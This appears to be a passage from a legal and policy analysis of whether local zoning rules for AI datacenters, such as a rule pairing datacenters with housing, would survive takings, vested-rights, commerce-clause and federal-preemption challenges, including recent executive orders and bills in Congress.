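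Congress can't order states or cities to pass zoning laws, but it can attach conditions to federal money. The conditions must be clear and related to a federal interest, and the sum can't be so large that states have no real choice. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. A small bonus in housing grants for places with mixed-use datacenter rules would probably pass that test. But Congress can regulate datacenters directly, as the Sanders moratorium bill would, so it has little reason to act through local zoning.

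### Limits on permit conditions

The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The Supreme Court has therefore limited what a city can demand in return for a building permit. In *Nollan* (1987), a California agency let the owners of a beachfront lot build a house only if they gave the public a path across it. In *Dolan* (1994), an Oregon city wanted part of an owner's land for flood control and traffic improvements. The owners won both cases. Such a condition must have an "essential nexus" with a legitimate land-use interest and "rough proportionality" to the project's effects.

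In *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024), the Court held that legislatures must obey these limits too. The county had required George Sheetz to pay a $23,420 traffic fee before putting a small prefabricated house on his land. The justices did not decide whether a fee schedule for a whole class of projects must be tailored as closely as a condition on a single project. Justice Gorsuch thought the same test applied to both, while Justice Kavanaugh and two others stressed that the Court had never forbidden reasonable schedules. In July 2025 a California appeals court upheld the fee. According to the law firm BBK (2025), the county could rely on credible data and a reasonable method without calculating the effect of each property.

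These limits might not apply to a mixed-use rule. Justice Sotomayor wrote that they apply only if a permit condition would be a taking outside the permit process. A developer that builds apartments beside its servers still owns the apartments and can rent them out, so the rule resembles an ordinary restriction on how owners may use land. This is an inference, and a developer could reply that ordinary restrictions don't force anyone to build apartments.

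A city that demanded ownership of the homes, or money in place of them, would have a harder time in court, because it would have to show that the datacenter creates a need for that much housing. If a campus like Abilene's brought 500 permanent workers who each needed a home, the half-and-half rule would require about 3,900 homes, nearly eight times as many. Governor Hochul's suggested payment of $1 million per megawatt could fail for the same reason if New York made it a condition of a permit. A 1,000-megawatt campus would owe $1 billion, but if it were quiet and had its own power, it might cost its neighbors far less than that. A requirement for sound walls would be much easier to defend.

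Citing AI risk as the reason would make the rule harder to defend. The Court treats unrelated demands as extortion, and gives the example of a planning commission that refuses a permit unless the owner hosts its holiday party. Apartments don't make AI safer, so a city with no other reason for the rule would struggle to justify requiring them.

A government may have to compensate a landowner even if its rule doesn't require the owner to hand anything over, if the rule removes too much of the land's value or upsets expectations the owner relied on when investing. Landowners seldom win these claims. A farmer who can no longer sell to a datacenter company can still farm the land, and would probably lose such a claim unless the state has an unusually generous compensation law like Arizona's.

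### Projects that already have approval

Developers are in a stronger position once they have approval and have spent money, because the doctrine of vested rights can let a project that has gone far enough continue under the old rules. States differ on how far is enough. Washington State generally protects a developer who has filed a complete building permit application. In Virginia, the developer must have relied in good faith on a significant government act allowing the specific project, and must have taken on substantial obligations or expenses. Many other states require a valid permit and substantial work or spending.

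Virginia's approach helps explain why Loudoun County's board hesitated to end the exemption for 23 unbuilt datacenters. But developers can rely on an approval only while it remains in effect, so the Digital Gateway's developers had little to rely on after judges voided their rezonings. A council that debates a new rule for months gives other developers time to secure their rights, which is one reason to adopt a short moratorium at the start.

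Because of vested rights, a rule adopted in early 2027 would spare most of the capacity due to open before 2029. A federal halt could apply to approved projects, as the Sanders bill would, but their owners would have a better claim to compensation than owners of empty land. A temporary halt is safer from such claims, since the Supreme Court held in 2002 that a 32-month building pause around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

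Lawsuits can defeat a local rule without a final judgment. Developers have challenged moratoriums in court, and several places have already rescinded or replaced theirs, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*. A small township may settle even when it would probably win, because it can't afford to litigate. A state that wanted the rule to last could help most by paying for its towns' lawyers.

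### Burdens on interstate commerce

The Constitution also restricts local laws that burden trade between states, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Courts nearly always strike down a law that favors local businesses over outsiders, but they normally uphold one that treats both alike unless its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

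A mixed-use rule should pass this test easily if it applies to every datacenter in the city. A council would risk failing it by exempting local companies or by admitting only datacenters that serve local customers. The AI ordinance is somewhat more open to challenge than the housing one because its main benefit would be global and hard to prove, while customers everywhere would bear the cost of scarcer computing. Even so, the pork decision makes this a weak ground for challenging a rule about buildings inside the city.

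### Federal orders and federal land

President Trump's executive orders favor datacenters but do not override local zoning, so a company still needs whatever approvals the city or county requires. Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), covers AI datacenters that need more than 100 MW of new power. It directs federal agencies to speed up their environmental reviews and permits and to offer support such as loans and tax incentives.

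The order also offers companies sites on federal land, including military bases. American Journal News reports that Trump and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum want datacenters on public land partly to get around state and local opposition. Local governments generally can't zone the federal government's own activities on that land. Their power over a private company that leases it is less clear and depends on the federal statute involved. A mixed-use rule might therefore not apply to a datacenter there, though its power lines could still need state or local approval.

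On December 11, 2025, Trump signed a second order, this one on state AI laws. Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), told the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over AI laws that conflict with the president's policy. It also cut off some broadband funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. The order calls for legislation to override conflicting state laws, but the proposal must spare otherwise lawful state rules on "AI compute and data center infrastructure," apart from general permitting reforms. The White House kept an exception for zoning in the framework it sent to Congress in March 2026, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. Lawfare calls it arguably the framework's most notable exception.

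The order's exception limits the proposed legislation but not the task force, which could sue over a datacenter rule if it regarded the rule as a state AI law. A noise limit would hardly count as one, but an ordinance whose stated aim is to slow AI might. The task force would still have to persuade a court that the ordinance violated the Constitution or a federal law, because an executive order can't cancel a local law by itself.

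### Bills in Congress

Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. A narrower House proposal in June 2026 would have overridden them for three years, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Its sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month. Other members have proposed to protect local control of datacenters, as described in WKAR's *Barrett legislation would bar federal override of local data center decisions* (2026), Ripon Advance's *Bresnahan's Local Control Protection Act addresses data center development* (2026) and Engadget's *Ro Khanna calls for the right to oppose data centers*:

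| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Stop states from adding duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports |
| Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act | Barrett (R) | Stop federal agencies from overriding local decisions or using federal money to pressure local governments |
| Local Control Protection Act | Bresnahan (R) | Shield local governments that refuse datacenters from developers' lawsuits |
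| Protecting Our Public Lands from Data Centers Act | Dexter (D) | Ban datacenters on public land |
| Data Center Bill of Rights (resolution) | Khanna (D) | Call for communities to be able to refuse datacenters without being overruled by their state |

The FRONTIER Act should not affect a mixed-use rule, because none of its three subjects is land use. In November, Trahan also published a revised outline that would let stronger state laws stand. Bresnahan's bill could matter most to a small township, which would no longer have to choose between accepting a datacenter and paying for a long lawsuit.

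All of these proposals expire in January 2027, when Democrats take over the House with at least 259 seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A majority that campaigned against datacenters is unlikely to force them on unwilling towns, and the president's own framework would leave zoning to the states. For the next two years, a state legislature or a developer's lawsuit is therefore more likely than Congress to overturn a mixed-use rule.
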